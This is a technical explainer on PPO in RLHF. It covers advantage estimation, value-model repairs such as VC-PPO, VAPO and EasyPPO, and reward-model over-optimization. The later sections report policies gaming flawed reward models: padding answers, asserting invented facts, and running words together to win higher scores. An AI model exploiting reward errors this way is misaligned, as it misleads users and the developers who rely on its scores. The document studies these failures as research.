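
The reward model gives one score to an answer of 300 tokens, any of which may have helped or hurt. PPO uses the value model's predictions to divide the credit among them. It could instead credit every token with the full score, and over enough answers the harmful tokens would still become less likely, because they appear more often in bad answers than in good ones. But each answer would then provide very little information about any one token.

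The usual way to turn these predictions into advantages is generalized advantage estimation (GAE). Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed it for simulated robots that learned to run and stand up. It starts from the error in the prediction at each token:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt with everything written before position $t$, and $V(s_t)$ is the value model's prediction at that point. $r_t$ is any reward that arrives at the token. In standard RLHF that means the token's KL penalty and, at the last token, the reward model's score as well. The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards, and developers of language models usually set it to 1, which means no reduction. The advantage is a weighted sum of the errors from this token to the end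 of the answer:

$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, with positions numbered from 0, and $\lambda$, which is between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the sum effectively reaches.

In the earlier answer about career enthusiasm, the value model's prediction drops from 0.6 to 0.1 when the policy begins its third idea with "Quit", so the error at that token is −0.5. If the sentence turns out to be "Quit checking email after dinner" and the whole answer scores 0.8, the value model's prediction has to rise by 0.7 at some point before the end. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the advantage of "Quit" depends on $\lambda$ and on how soon this correction comes.

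| $\lambda$ | Correction 1 token later | Correction 20 tokens later | Correction 100 tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.95 | +0.17 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| 0.99 | +0.19 | +0.07 | −0.24 |
| 1 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

When $\lambda$ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel out, and the advantage is the actual reward minus the prediction before the token, or 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. When $\lambda$ is 0, the advantage is only the immediate change in the prediction.

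Neither extreme is always right. If most answers that continue with "Quit" tell the reader to resign and earn about 0.1, then −0.5 is the correct advantage, and +0.2 reflects one lucky continuation. This kind of luck is variance, which averages out over many rollouts. But if the value model is wrong about the word, then −0.5 is biased, and PPO will make the same mistake in every rollout that contains the word. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than variance because it can lead training to a poor result even with unlimited data. They also show that setting $\lambda$ below 1 adds bias only when the value model is inaccurate, whereas setting $\gamma$ below 1 adds bias even when the value model is accurate.

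The usual $\lambda$ of 0.95 comes from games and simulated robots, where rewards accumulate along the way and their sum is very noisy. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017), a lower $\lambda$ made simulated robots learn faster at first, but values closer to 1 gave better results in the end. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still rates the bias at 0.95 as low, but cautions that it depends on the quality of the value model and the length of the sequence, which is very long for language models.

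### How the final reward fades

With $\gamma$ at 1 and $\lambda$ at 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.60 in the advantage of a token 10 steps earlier. The weight falls to $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, at 100 steps and to about $5\times10^{-23}$ at 1,000 steps. If the final score were 5 instead of −5, the advantage of a token 100 steps from the end would change by only 0.06, provided the value model's predictions stayed the same. The weights add up to about 20, so the advantage of an early token mostly reflects how the predictions change over the next few dozen tokens.

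This would be harmless if the value model were accurate. But standard PPO code uses the same $\lambda$ to compute the value model's training target, the advantage plus the current prediction, $A_t + V(s_t)$. For an early token, this target consists almost entirely of the value model's own predictions for later tokens. If those are wrong, the value model learns to make the same mistake earlier in the answer. The real reward takes many updates to influence these early predictions, and meanwhile the policy is already learning from them while they are unreliable.

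When $\lambda$ is 1, the target at every token is the reward the answer went on to receive, so training the value model is ordinary regression on observed results. These targets are noisier, because an answer that starts well can still end badly, but they don't depend on the value model's earlier errors.

### Starting the value model from a reward model

Many developers have followed InstructGPT in starting the value model as a copy of the reward model, since both take in text and output a number. Reward-model training uses only the number at the end of a finished answer. It doesn't determine the outputs at earlier positions, which tend to be low because the text up to that point is incomplete. A value model, however, needs to predict a high reward after seeing only half of a good answer.

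Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, examined the effect of this mismatch on long chains of thought, the step-by-step working that reasoning models write before their final answer. At the start of training, the value model's predictions rose from token to token, and the earliest tokens had the most inflated advantages. Even a small rise can do this. If the prediction rises by 0.01 at every token without justification and $\lambda$ is 0.95, the errors add up to 0.20 for a token far from the end, but to less than 0.05 for each of the last five tokens. PPO will then favor early tokens regardless of what they are.

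In experiments by Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance, the policy's responses became much shorter soon after training began, and its scores fell. They blame the biased advantages, because the reward came from a program that checked only the final answer and didn't reward brevity. They don't fully explain why inflated advantages on early tokens should shorten responses. Their better evidence is that the shortening stopped when they repaired the value model before training the policy.

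They call the repair value pretraining. They freeze the policy, let it write answers, and train the value model on the actual rewards with $\lambda$ at 1 until its error is low. PPO then starts from this value model. The error fell quickly at first, which they interpret as the model finding the right range of values, and then slowly, which they interpret as the model learning which tokens lead to success. A brief warm-up might achieve only the first. After 100 steps of PPO, the policy scored 20.6% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 steps, and 25.1% with 150. They suspect that the longest pretraining overfitted the value model.

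### Repairs for long reasoning in 2025

Yuan and colleagues combined value pretraining with decoupled GAE in a method called value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). Decoupled GAE uses a $\lambda$ of 1 for the value model's targets and 0.95 for the policy's advantages, so the value model learns from the full reward at every token while the policy still gets less noisy advantages. They tested VC-PPO on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, after fine-tuning it on a few dozen examples of the required format. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty.

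| Training, with a context limit of 8,000 tokens | AIME problems solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO without decoupled GAE | 29.4% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% |

The paper's introduction reports an improvement from 5.6 to 49.0, but the 49.0 comes from a run with a 16,000-token limit. The like-for-like improvement, from 5.6 to 41.9, is still very large.

The paper has weaker evidence on how much each repair contributes. It reports no run with decoupled GAE but without value pretraining. The run without decoupled GAE has the same AIME scores as a run in another comparison that used a $\lambda$ of 1 for both the policy and the value model. If these are the same run, its reward did not fade at all, and its 29.4% shows only that the policy needs a $\lambda$ below 1. In that other comparison, scores barely changed when the policy's $\lambda$ varied from 0.95 to 0.99 (41.3% and 41.9%), but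 they fell to 34.3% at 0.9 and to 29.4% at 1. The value model seems to train well on noisy targets, but noise in the policy's advantages is harmful.

A follow-up from an overlapping group at ByteDance, *VAPO* (2025), fills part of this gap. It starts from the same Qwen model without any fine-tuning on examples, and adds five more changes to value pretraining and decoupled GAE. One of them adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length of the answer:

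$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha\, l}$$

Here $l$ is the answer's length in tokens and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The formula gives 0.95 for an answer of 400 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.9975 for 8,000. The GAE weights then sum to about 5% of the answer's length, so an advantage in the 8,000-token answer reflects changes over about 400 tokens instead of 20. Whatever the length, the final reward reaches the first token with a weight of only about $e^{-20}$, or two billionths. Early tokens therefore still depend on the value model, and the method works only if that model has learned to predict well from its own targets, in which the final reward is not diminished.

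| Training | Average score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without decoupled GAE | 33 |
| VAPO without length-adjusted $\lambda$ | 45 |
| VAPO without any one of the other four changes | 46 to 55 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |

The three changes to the value model and GAE matter most, and leaving out value pretraining brings back the collapse almost completely. The other changes include a higher upper clip limit and repeated sampling of each prompt. *VAPO* reports three runs of the full method, each of which peaked at 60 or 61 without a crash. It gives only one score for each version with a change missing, so differences of a few points among those versions may be chance, but the drop from 60 to 11 without value pretraining is hard to explain by chance.

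These results suggest that the problem lies more in PPO's inherited defaults than in using a value model. A rule-based checker supplied the reward, so there was no particular need to start the value model from a reward model, and the setting of 0.95 came from different kinds of tasks. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025), a theoretical critique, still lists the value model's accuracy as an unsolved problem and calls for value models better suited to symbolic reasoning.

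### Unfinished answers and the wrong target

Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) reported in *EasyPPO* that PPO still collapsed after they corrected many of these defaults. They trained the value model alone for 30 steps before changing the policy, and their ordinary PPO used a $\lambda$ of 1 throughout, so the final reward did not fade for earlier tokens. They also made only one policy update on each batch of rollouts, so outdated data can't explain the collapses, and PPO's clip had almost no effect. They identified two further problems, both in the value model's training.

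The first arises from answers that reach the length limit before they finish. Such an answer usually receives a low reward, even if its reasoning was sound, so developers often leave truncated rollouts out of the policy update. Leaving them out of the value model's training as well changes the goal of the whole procedure, even though it seems consistent.

Suppose half the rollouts for a prompt finish, with an average reward of 0.8, and the other half hit the length limit and get a reward of 0. The average over all rollouts is 0.4, but a value model trained only on finished rollouts will predict 0.8. A finished answer with a reward of 0.7 then gets an advantage of −0.1, and PPO makes it less likely. If the value model had predicted 0.4, the answer's advantage would have been +0.3.

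The general result follows from a short derivation. Let $C$ stand for the rollout finishing within the limit, $P(C)$ for the probability of this, and $R$ for the reward. $\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that the policy writes the rollout $\tau$, and $\nabla$ is the slope with respect to the policy's parameters. The average reward of finished rollouts is a fraction:

$$E[R \mid C] = \frac{\sum_{\tau \in C} \pi(\tau) R(\tau)}{P(C)}$$

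A change in the policy alters both the top and the bottom, so the slope is

$$\nabla E[R \mid C] = E[R\,\nabla \log \pi(\tau) \mid C] - E[R \mid C]\,\nabla \log P(C)$$

The average of $\nabla \log \pi(\tau)$ over finished rollouts equals $\nabla \log P(C)$. If PPO updates the policy only on finished rollouts and subtracts the prediction $V$ from each reward, the average update is therefore

$$E[(R - V)\,\nabla \log \pi(\tau) \mid C] = \nabla E[R \mid C] + \big(E[R \mid C] - V\big)\,\nabla \log P(C)$$

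The term $\nabla E[R \mid C]$ improves the answers that finish, and the other term makes finishing more likely. When the value model is also trained only on finished rollouts, $V$ equals $E[R \mid C]$, and the term that promotes finishing disappears. The policy can then write longer and longer answers without penalty, as long as the few that finish are good. When the value model is trained on all rollouts, the bracket in the example is 0.8 − 0.4, so PPO pushes the policy towards finishing. The derivation treats a whole answer as one choice and assumes an accurate value model. Zhou and colleagues note that the identity need not hold token by token.

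Their experiment matches the prediction. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they left truncated rollouts out of both updates, the reward of finished answers rose, but almost every answer eventually hit the limit and the overall reward stayed low. Without filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Leaving truncated rollouts out of only the policy update worked best, though the reward still dropped suddenly near step 160.

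### Prompts with noisy rewards

The remaining instability led them to the other problem, which is that some prompts have much noisier rewards than others. Their analysis concerns the value model's last layer. For a prompt $s$, the average squared size of that layer's gradient is

$$E\big[\lVert \nabla_W L \rVert^2 \mid s\big] = \lVert h(s) \rVert^2 \Big[\big(V(s) - E[R \mid s]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(R \mid s)\Big]$$

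$L$ is the value model's loss, $W$ is the weights of the last layer, and $h(s)$ is that layer's input. The first term in the brackets is the squared error of the prediction, and the second is the variance of the reward. As the predictions improve, the error shrinks but the variance remains.

Suppose the value model's prediction is off by 0.1 for each of two prompts. The first prompt's rewards have a standard deviation of only 0.02. For the second, half the answers earn 0 and half earn 1, so the standard deviation is 0.5. The second prompt's gradient is then typically about five times as large, even though the prediction error is the same for both. This noise would average out over a huge number of prompts, but each batch in the programming experiments had only 16, with 32 answers per prompt.

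EasyPPO makes three changes to ordinary PPO:

- It leaves truncated rollouts out of the policy update but keeps them in the value model's training.
- It divides each prompt's contribution to the value model's loss by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards. A lower limit on the divisor, 0.075 in the programming experiments, prevents enormous weights for prompts whose rewards barely vary.
- It splits each batch into four value-model updates instead of one.

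The last change splits each batch into four parts, with one update per part, to limit a side effect of gradient clipping. This clipping is separate from PPO's clip and shrinks any gradient above a maximum size. If one extreme answer makes the gradient of a 512-answer batch ten times the maximum, clipping shrinks the contribution of the other 511 answers tenfold. With the split, this affects only the other 127 answers in the same part, but smaller parts average out less noise. Without the weighting by standard deviation, the split turned a temporary drop in performance into a lasting collapse. Training with the weighting was stable with either one or four updates.

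### EasyPPO's scores and collapses

Zhou and colleagues compared five methods on three tasks. FrontierCS is a set of open-ended programming problems with graded scores, AIME24 consists of the 2024 exam problems, and Search-R1 tests whether a model can answer questions by making several searches. One of the methods, HL-Gauss PPO, uses a value model that predicts a distribution over possible rewards instead of a single number. The table gives each method's best validation score during training, on a scale of 0 to 100.

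| Method | FrontierCS | AIME24 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, truncated rollouts left out of policy update | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| HL-Gauss PPO | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| VAPO, without one of its extra losses | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

The abstract gives relative gains over PPO of 14.89%, 2.28% and 9.47%, which are 1.92, 1.46 and 3.74 percentage points. The main comparison has one run per method and task, so it doesn't show whether gains this small would recur if the runs were repeated. On AIME24, which has 30 problems, a gain of 1.46 points means solving less than half a problem more per attempt, averaged over 32 attempts.

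The training curves are stronger evidence for EasyPPO than the best scores are. PPO, VAPO and PPO with the filtered policy update all improved at first on Search-R1, then fell almost to zero on each of the seven test sets. Every method except EasyPPO collapsed on at least one task. A table of best scores doesn't show this because each model's best score comes from before its collapse.

The group repeated only the FrontierCS experiment, with three runs of EasyPPO and three of PPO with the filtered policy update. Two of the filtered-update runs collapsed, and none of the EasyPPO runs did. This supports the claim but doesn't settle it, because if two collapses fell at random among the six runs, both would be filtered-update runs one time in five. The runs also differed in some technical settings, such as the number of processors.

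VAPO lost to ordinary PPO on two of the three tasks here, but this PPO already had a warmed-up value model and a $\lambda$ of 1. In 2025, VAPO had beaten a version of PPO that scored 5 on AIME 2024. The two papers use different base models, so their scores aren't comparable. Still, whether a method beats "vanilla PPO" depends heavily on which defaults the baseline includes.

Zhou and colleagues also tracked explained variance, a common measure of how well the value model's predictions account for differences in reward. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score means the predictions are worse than guessing the same number every time. For HL-Gauss PPO on FrontierCS, explained variance came close to 1 only after the policy had collapsed, presumably because a broken policy's rewards are easy to predict. An accurate value model therefore doesn't prove that a run is healthy.

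### Dividing a preference reward among sentences

All the EasyPPO experiments use rewards that a program can compute, not human preferences. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study how to divide credit when the reward comes from a learned model. They argue that people judge answers by claims, refusals and tone, which are properties of sentences, and that spreading a noisy preference score directly over tokens can make training less stable.

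Their method deletes a word from a sentence, scores the altered answer again with the reward model, and repeats this up to three times for each sentence. From the changes in score and meaning it estimates how much the sentence influences the reward, and gives each sentence a share of the total. A small network then divides that share among the sentence's tokens. In the implementation, these shares only adjust the size of an advantage computed for the whole answer:

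$$A_t = A_{\text{answer}}\,\big[(1 - m) + m \cdot \text{clip}(w_t / \bar{w})\big]$$

$w_t$ is the token's share, $\bar{w}$ is the average share, and $m$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The shares are never negative, so every token's advantage normally has the same sign as the answer's. If the career answer has a positive advantage, a harmful word in it will still become more likely, though by less than the other words if its share is small. The paper describes advantages that all have the same sign as a cause of instability in ordinary RLHF, but its formula does not remove them.

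The main experiments trained Gemma-2-9B on Anthropic's public preference data, using PPO with a $\lambda$ of 0.95. Judged by a larger reward model, S2T-RLHF's answers beat those from ordinary RLHF in 51.1% of comparisons and lost in 39.5%. With two other pairs of policy and reward model, judged by GPT-4o-mini, S2T-RLHF won by 58.1% to 28.4% and by 56.8% to 29.8%. No people judged the answers. On the main dataset, S2T-RLHF led SCAR, an existing method that divides rewards among tokens, by only 45.8% to 44.1%.

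For stability, Chen and colleagues report averages over three seeds, with lower figures counting as better.

| Measure | Ordinary RLHF, early | S2T-RLHF, early | Ordinary RLHF, late | S2T-RLHF, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-to-step change in PPO's objective | 0.0113 | 0.0010 | 0.0111 | 0.0072 |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 0.0041 | 0.0042 | 0.0052 | 0.0084 |
| Variance of reward scores | 0.107 | 0.248 | 0.241 | 0.455 |

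The objective fluctuates much less under S2T-RLHF than under ordinary RLHF early in training, but this gap shrinks to about a third by the end. The policy also drifts further from the reference model under S2T-RLHF, and its reward scores vary more. Most of these differences are smaller than the reported spreads. For the early change in the objective, the spread is 0.034 for ordinary RLHF and 0.013 for S2T-RLHF. The evidence that S2T-RLHF produces better answers, at least as other models judge them, is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes training more stable.

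In a single illustrative run at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, two similar token-level methods, SCAR and ABC, fell to negative rewards and stayed there for much of training, while S2T-RLHF did not. At the ordinary settings, even standard RLHF showed no sign of collapse.

### What carries over to human preferences

The reward fades by the same arithmetic wherever it comes from. In a 150-token chat answer, a $\lambda$ of 0.95 leaves the first token with about 0.0005 of the final score. Chen and colleagues used this setting in ordinary RLHF runs that didn't collapse, so the fading alone isn't enough to cause a collapse. Chat answers are shorter than long mathematical reasoning, so errors have fewer tokens over which to accumulate.

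In RLHF, the KL penalty usually enters the reward at every token, but in these reasoning experiments Yuan and colleagues used no penalty and Zhou and colleagues kept theirs out of the reward. With a $\lambda$ of 0.95, the advantage estimate for an early token includes the penalties for nearby tokens almost in full, but reflects the quality of the answer only through the value model. If the value model is poor, the policy may respond mainly to the penalty in the early part of its answers. This follows from the GAE formula, but none of these papers tests it.

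The mismatch from starting the value model from a reward model should carry over to RLHF most directly, since the practice began there. PPO-max already trains the value model before the policy starts to change. The collapses that Lin and colleagues saw with a learned reward model are also consistent with a faulty value model, since their fix included retraining the value model alone. But they restored an earlier policy at the same time, so the value model's faults may have been a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

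EasyPPO's derivation about truncated answers holds for any reward, but it matters only where many answers reach the length limit and developers exclude them from the value model's training. Its weighting by standard deviation might suit RLHF, because reward models give graded scores whose spread can vary from prompt to prompt, much as it does on FrontierCS. But estimating that spread requires several answers to each prompt, and PPO often samples only one.

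Training on a reward model of human preferences with and without each repair, over several seeds, would settle whether the repairs help in RLHF. VC-PPO, VAPO and EasyPPO all leave out this experiment. Even a perfect value model would only predict the reward model's scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which divides the reward model's score among the tokens, has the same limit. If the reward model gives a bad answer a high score, the method passes that mistake on to the policy.

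## The reward model and runs that score higher while getting worse

PPO optimizes the reward model's score, which is only an estimate of what people would prefer. Much of what researchers report as PPO's instability is over-optimization, which can occur even when the optimizer works as intended.

### How the policy finds the reward model's errors

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example without reinforcement learning. A policy wrote many answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a small reward model selected the highest-scoring one. It selected "A sponge" from 10 answers, but from 100 it selected one about a tornado, "a swirling cloud of swirling air". The small model scored the sponge at 0.23 and the tornado at 0.90, while a much larger reward model, which stood in for human judgment, scored them at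 0.48 and −0.34. A larger set of answers was more likely to include one that the small model badly overrated. A single riddle proves little, and the small model selected a sensible answer about potholes from 30,000, but the averages over many prompts show the same problem.

PPO makes this kind of selection gradually:

1. The reward model has learned from comparisons between answers like the SFT model's. On such answers its errors are modest and go in both directions.
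2. PPO makes overrated answers more common and underrated ones rarer. The average error over the policy's answers becomes positive, although the reward model hasn't changed.
3. The policy begins to write answers unlike any that labellers compared. Suppose the longer answers to the career prompt were usually the better ones, because most of the short ones were lazy. The reward model has learned that length is good, which is roughly true between 50 and 200 tokens. At 600 tokens the extra text is padding, but the training data contain no comparison that would correct the score.
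4. The padded answers get positive advantages, so the policy pads more.

Steps 2 and 3 have different consequences. Suppose the reward model's score $\hat{X}$ is the true quality $X$ plus random noise $Z$, all measured from their averages. If both parts follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of an answer with score $\hat{x}$ is

$$E[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

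If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of any gain in score is a gain in quality, so quality still rises, but more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute a decline in quality mainly to the errors in step 3, which grow as the policy moves beyond what the training data cover.

### The curves of 2022

Measuring a decline takes many human judgments, which Gao and colleagues considered too expensive. Instead, they treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Then they trained policies with PPO against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. They set the KL penalty to zero in most runs.

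The gold score first rose and then fell. For PPO, this curve fitted it well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, in standard deviations. KL is the divergence of the trained policy from the starting one, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each reward model. The curve peaks where its slope, $a - b - b\log d$, is zero, which is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The gain falls back to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, where the KL divergence is $e^2$ (about 7.4) times its value at the peak. The numbers below use invented constants, with $a = 1$, to show the shape of the curve.

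| KL from the starting policy | True gain, $b$ = 0.40 | True gain, $b$ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| 20 | 1.79 | 2.13 |
| 64 | 1.35 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 1.94 |
| 148 | 0.01 | 1.53 |

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, while $a$ stayed about the same. In the table, lowering $b$ by an eighth moves the peak from a KL of 20 to 41. A slightly better reward model makes a large difference only when the policy moves far from its starting point.

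Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The gold score rose and fell in a similar way, following the curve $d(a - bd)$. They chose this formula after seeing data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. PPO used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same gain or damage, so KL is a poor measure for comparing methods. At equal reward-model scores, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak in gold score.

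In these experiments, a KL penalty worked like early stopping, halting the policy at some point along the curve without raising the curve. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that a penalty allowed longer stable runs, since a policy that stays before the peak never shows the decline. Gao and colleagues caution that the finding may be sensitive to their settings, which were mostly PPO defaults.

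The amount of comparison data mattered more than the size of the policy. A 6-billion-parameter policy had less to gain than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

The curve also suggests a remedy, which is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. If the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, and the constants stay the same, the gain becomes

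$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

With $b$ at 0.40, four rounds would raise the gain at a KL of 20 from 1.79 to about 4.3. Gao and colleagues derived the formula but did not test it, and they expect it to fail for very short rounds. The formula links RLHF's instability to its cost, because each round needs more human labels.

These early results come from GPT-3 models and use a gold reward model, with no noise in its labels, in place of human judges. The curves don't show any difference between the gold model's scores and real people's judgments.

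### What later work added

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that over-optimization also occurs in DPO and related methods, which train no separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged quality, the PPO curve fitted these methods well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL and quality, but it did not cure over-optimization and may have made it worse.

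Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the quality of every possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which a share $p$ is relevant to any new prompt. If $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the expected gain $\Delta$ obeys

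$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Both limits come from the same kind of calculation. For any $t > 0$, the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, which is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The limit from the data is the same with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$. With 30,000 comparisons and one relevant answer in a thousand, the logarithm is about 4.1, so allowing a KL above 4.1 can't raise the limit on the gain and only gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

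Aouad and colleagues checked the data limit with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, the proposed $\sqrt{\log M}$ rule explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish from the proposed rule in this experiment, though $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better in the noiseless runs with the larger reward models. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about a quarter.

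The experiments used best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the ideal result of KL-penalised training. They trained no policy and used no human judges, so it is still unknown whether PPO follows the same rule.

### Smooth losses and longer answers in plain PPO

Zheng and colleagues saw pattern collapse in plain PPO while the losses looked smooth. This is over-optimization in a setting where people were among the judges. As the answers grew longer, the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model rose and its perplexity fell, meaning that the policy became more certain of its own wording. A policy that has settled on a few high-reward patterns would produce all of these changes.

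The distribution of rewards kept its shape during the stable period and developed a long tail after the collapse. Zheng and colleagues expect the best policy to appear before the collapse because prompts differ in how much reward an answer can receive.

Their reward models had flaws consistent with the longer answers. In the Chinese test pairs on which the reward model and the labellers disagreed most, the answer that the reward model preferred was notably longer and often contained invented facts. In the equivalent English pairs, the reward model gave low scores to answers that admitted to lacking information. When one user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry, the reward model preferred an answer that confidently called it a porridge to one that asked for more details. Length and perplexity moved in similar ways early in training under every variant of PPO they tried, which they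 took as a possible sign of bias in the reward model.

Standard accuracy tests can miss such flaws. After 200 training steps, the reward model was about as accurate on held-out comparisons as after a full pass through the data, but PPO runs that started from the 200-step version gave unsatisfactory results.

The warning signs are cheap to monitor because they require no judges, but they are unreliable. Answers may also grow longer because the policy has become more thorough, and in the collapses that Lin and colleagues reported, answers got shorter. A developer still needs people or an independent model to compare samples from time to time.

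### Two bad runs out of four

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They ran the whole procedure, from SFT to PPO, with four different seeds for each size. Most of the literature lacks such repeated runs. All runs used the same learning rate and a KL weight of 0.05. GPT-3.5 then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones.

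Larger models did better, and GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B model's summaries nearly 80% of the time. But two of the four 1B runs ended with KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. One of these policies had learned to leave out the spaces between words, producing strings such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

The two runs succeeded by PPO's measure, because their total reward was higher than in the other 1B runs even after the KL penalty. At a weight of 0.05, a KL of 85 lowers the reward by 4.25 points, which is over two and a half times the standard deviation of the 1B reward models' scores on the validation data. The reward model's higher scores for the run-together text more than made up for that penalty. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a KL of 85 means the policy made a typical token about five times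 as probable as the SFT model did.

Each policy learned from a reward model of its own size, and the small reward models were the weakest:

| Size of policy and reward model | Agreement with human labels | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | About 40% |
| 2.8B | 66.9% | 72.6% |
| 6.9B | 68.9% | 76.7% |

On one batch of validation data, the 1B reward models agreed with the labellers 50.8% of the time, which is about chance. Huang and colleagues mention no over-optimized runs at the larger sizes. If the two over-optimized runs had fallen at random among the twelve, both would be 1B runs one time in eleven, so the pattern is suggestive but not conclusive. The policies also differed in size, but Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly affected over-optimization, so the reward model is the likelier cause.

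The 1B reward models disagreed with the judge, GPT-3.5, more often than they agreed with it, so a policy trained with them might score poorly even if people liked its summaries. This could lower the scores of all the 1B runs, but almost anyone would consider a summary without spaces bad.

The large spread between the seeds reflects more than the randomness of PPO, because each seed also had its own SFT model and reward model. Perhaps all four 1B reward models overrated text without spaces and only two policies learned to produce it, or perhaps only two of the reward models had this flaw. We can't tell which from the 1B reward models' overall accuracy, which had a standard deviation of just 0.2 percentage points across the four seeds. Reward models that look equally good on a validation set can therefore lead to very different policies.

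### A 7B and a 72B reward model

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, report a similar contrast from a more recent NVIDIA training programme. They describe their loss as a form of GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no value model, so a faulty value model apparently can't explain their collapses. Their reward models ranged from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

With the 7B reward model, training collapsed early. Three measures helped: a KL penalty, averaging the loss within each answer before averaging over answers, and reward shaping. Averaging over all tokens at once makes an answer of 2,000 tokens count ten times as much as one of 200, and Wang and colleagues found that averaging within each answer first restrained growth in length. Reward shaping normalizes the rewards within each group of answers and applies the tanh function, which keeps them between −1 and 1. An answer three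 standard deviations above the average then gets a reward of 0.995, only about 1.3 times the 0.76 for an answer one standard deviation above.

The table gives the best checkpoint from each run. ArenaHard uses a model to judge responses to difficult user prompts, and its style-controlled version adjusts for features such as length and formatting. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

| Reward model | Techniques | Step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style-controlled | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
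|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | KL weight 0.001, loss averaged over tokens | 350 | 46.63 | 43.05 | 52.55 | 47.47 |
| 7B | KL weight 0.001, loss averaged by answer | 550 | 48.71 | 46.60 | 53.23 | 47.38 |
| 7B | The same with reward shaping | 950 | 50.78 | 45.76 | 51.20 | 47.96 |
| 72B | KL weight 0.001, loss averaged by answer, reward shaping | 500 | 90.03 | 89.11 | 73.80 | 65.66 |
| 72B | No KL penalty, loss averaged over tokens | 600 | 91.04 | 89.37 | 75.03 | 65.86 |

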